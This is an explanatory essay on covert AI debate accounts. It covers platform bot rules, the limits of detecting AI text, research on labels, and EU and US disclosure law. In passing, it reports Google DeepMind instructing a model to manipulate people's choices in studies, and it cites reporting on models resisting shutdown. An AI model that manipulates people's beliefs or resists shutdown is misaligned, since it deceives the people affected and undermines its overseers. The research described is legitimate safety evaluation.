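AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT would not help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Refusal is harder when the request is innocent, because a request for arguments against a rent cap looks the same whether it comes from a student, a landlords' association or the operator of fifty covert accounts. Telling a model to be accurate, which weakened GPT-4o's case for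 conspiracy theories, wouldn't solve this problem, since an operator can post an accurate argument under a false identity.

Monitoring gives a company more evidence because it can review all of a customer's requests. But as OpenAI notes, threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. The model's developer may see the drafts while a forum sees only the posts, and the developer sees nothing if the operator runs an open model on its own computers.

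Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for in new models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

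*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests models' ability to manipulate people. Its researchers ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In some conditions, they told a model to manipulate people's choices about matters such as investments or dietary supplements. They measured how often it tried manipulative tactics and whether it succeeded. The model was least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another, so a reassuring result on supplements is weak evidence of safety in politics. Google DeepMind used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro.

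In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasiveness, although recent models had already reached its "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European requirements, covers harmful manipulation, which it defines to include influence operations. It sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

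Similarly, the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with regulation covers harmful manipulation, but the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy do not. Regulation is therefore probably one reason both companies still cover the subject.

OpenAI's argument for monitoring has merit, since a test of persuasiveness can't show who will run covert accounts. But without such tests, a company may not know that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. The frameworks concern severe harm, so a campaign about closing Mill Street would fall well below their thresholds. A company would have to stop it under its ordinary usage rules, by closing the customer's account.

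### Checking accounts

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules for automated accounts in a post on March 25, 2026. The post was headlined "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an "[App]" label on their profiles since March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

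Reddit asks users to prove they are human only if it detects signs of automation on their accounts. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks use on-device methods such as Face ID and passkeys, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit is also considering World ID, which scans people with a device called an orb and comes from a company run by Sam Altman.

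A passkey can show that someone approved a login, but not who wrote the comments or how many other accounts that person has. Checking that each person has only one account would do more against a false majority, but it requires some way to recognize people who have registered before. That creates a privacy risk, because anyone who could connect the registration to the account could expose a pseudonymous user. Huffman wants a system in which account information, usage data and identity never mix. Whether a system achieves this depends on its design and on who runs it, and users have little way to check either.

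Platforms can also look for coordination among accounts, such as similar timing, wording or targets. This can reveal an operation even when each comment looks ordinary. But a large forum contains so many pairs of accounts that some will look suspicious by chance. For example, 2,000 active users form about two million pairs, so a pattern that arises by chance in one pair in 100,000 will appear in about 20 pairs of unconnected people. Users who know each other cause further false alarms. Ten parents from one school may all oppose a road closure on the same evening because they just attended the same meeting.

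### Recognizing AI comments

Readers are poor at spotting AI text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a policy message by GPT-4o without saying who had written it. Only 31% thought it came from AI, while 39% thought a person had written it and the rest were unsure. Training may not help much. Even with GPT-3, which wrote less convincingly than later models, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling its text from human writing, and that brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

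Software has also been unreliable at detecting AI-written text, particularly when the text is short. A detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's evaluation and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, and withdrew it within six months. Detectors have improved since, but a short comment still contains little evidence of whether AI wrote it.

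Even a much better detector would flag many innocent people wherever AI text is rare. If AI wrote 100 of the 10,000 comments a forum received in a month, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones would flag 90 AI comments and 99 human ones. The risk also grows with each comment a person writes, so someone who writes 100 in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

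A moderator could reduce these errors by looking at an account's whole history. With the same detector, an honest user would average one flag per 100 comments, and an account that posted only AI text would average 90. Requiring 20 flags per 100 comments would separate them almost perfectly if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a person's style will do so repeatedly. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. A history of flags could therefore justify a closer look, but not a ban by itself.

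Marks that AI companies build into their output could be a more reliable way to detect AI-generated text than guesses based on style. European law now requires providers to include such marks. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply. It is too early to know how well the marks will work in forum comments, which leave little room for a statistical pattern in word choice.

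### Labels, warnings and persuasion

If a platform identifies an AI comment, it can label the comment as AI-written. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether such a label makes a message less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

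On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This result is consistent with a small loss of persuasiveness, but not one much greater than a sixth. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. The label also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

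Earlier findings were mixed. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, and another in which people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities. Both experiments asked what people thought of the messages. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured opinion on the policy before and after the message, which matters because someone may dislike the source of an argument and still accept its facts.

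The result might not hold for a comment that relies on a false biography. The messages in the experiment used evidence and expert opinion, and "expert AI model" is a flattering label. In the rent-cap thread, readers who saw a label would learn that the "tenant of twenty years" had never rented a home, and they would lose their reason to believe the testimony. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more human.

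Labels could also correct readers' impression of how many people hold a view, even if they didn't make any argument less persuasive. To count accurately, though, readers would need to know which accounts share an operator.

Warnings have shown little benefit so far. They made no substantial difference in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories. Only de Wynter and Yuan's very small listening test suggested a benefit. Gallegos and colleagues recommend media literacy education and cues about reliability, which their experiment did not test.

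### What the rules cover

As of December 2026, several rules could apply to software that argues with people while posing as one of them:

| Rule | Applies from | Would it cover a covert debate system? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 | Only if it seriously distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | National authorities |
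| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Yes, if the software replies to people directly | National authorities, in some cases the EU's AI Office |
| EU duty to label AI text on public issues | August 2, 2026 | Usually, if an organization runs it | National authorities, in some cases the AI Office |
| California's bot law | July 1, 2019 | Only if it tries to influence an election or a sale | Mainly the state attorney general |
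| Reddit's rules on automation | March 2026 | Yes, if automated accounts hide what they are | Reddit |

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is hard to apply here, although it sounds like the closest match. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban concerns techniques that materially distort people's behavior, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that it can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. But the ban also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, and a prosecutor would have trouble showing that a reader who changed their mind about Mill Street had suffered such harm.

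The disclosure duties in Article 50 fit better. A law passed in July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 but left the substance of these duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks as an example. An organization that builds such a system for its own use can count as its provider. The guidelines also call for AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for, which would address the problem of one operator running five accounts.

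The disclosure duty does not cover AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the exchange, but the mere possibility of human review is not enough. A researcher checked each of the Zurich team's replies before posting, so it is unclear whether the duty would cover the team's accounts. The Act also exempts systems that serve only scientific research. A similar experiment today might therefore escape the disclosure duty, but research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

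Organizations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, including local politics, have a separate duty to label it. They are exempt if a person has checked the substance of the text, including its facts, and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects whoever takes that responsibility to publish their identity and contact details, which a covert operator could hardly do without ending the deception. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt, so a resident could have a chatbot write a comment about their own street without labeling it.

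Anyone can complain to the national authorities, and fines for breaking the EU AI Act's disclosure rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A foreign operator falls under the Act if it directs its output at people in the EU, but authorities have to identify it before they can enforce the rules.

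American state laws are narrower. California's bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. It applies to large public platforms, and operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law would cover a covert system arguing about a rent cap on the California ballot, but probably not one arguing about a council's decision to close a street. Maine's 2025 law on chatbots that pose as people applies to trade and commerce, so it would not cover most political debate either.

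Platforms can act without proving harm or identifying the operator. Reddit prohibits automated accounts that hide what they are but allows comments written with AI, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Moderators can set stricter rules for their own communities, as r/changemyview's moderators have. Meta prohibits networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them, and X prohibits using inauthentic accounts to manipulate discussions. A covert debate system would break both companies' rules, but enforcement depends on how much effort each company puts into detection.

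### Objections to these rules

One objection is that disclosure rules restrict free speech. Anonymous argument has a long history in politics, and in 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required people to sign campaign leaflets. A bot label is less intrusive, because it tells readers that software wrote a post without necessarily naming the operator. A duty to name the operator needs a stronger justification, particularly where critics of the government face reprisals. The case for that duty is better when one operator runs many accounts.

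Rules about AI text can also burden people who are speaking for themselves. Someone who writes poorly in English, or has a disability that makes typing difficult, may use a chatbot to express a sincere opinion. A label on their comment could lead others to dismiss them as a bot. Reddit labels automated accounts but allows AI-assisted writing. This avoids much of the harm, but it does less to address organizations whose staff post AI-written comments by hand.

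Identity checks for everyone raise the strongest privacy objection. They would burden millions of honest users to catch a few operators, and a leak could be disastrous for someone discussing abuse or criticizing an employer. Checking only suspicious accounts limits the harm, but the burden then falls on people whom the software wrongly flags. These people need a way to appeal without revealing their names.

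When a tenants' union gives 50 members the same talking points, 50 people have chosen to support its position, whereas one operator posing as 50 tenants has no such support. This distinction matters because advocacy groups might object that they, too, coordinate supporters and supply them with arguments. A union that wants to use software can run a labeled bot, and if the result of Gallegos and colleagues holds in forums, the label would only slightly reduce the persuasive effect of its arguments.
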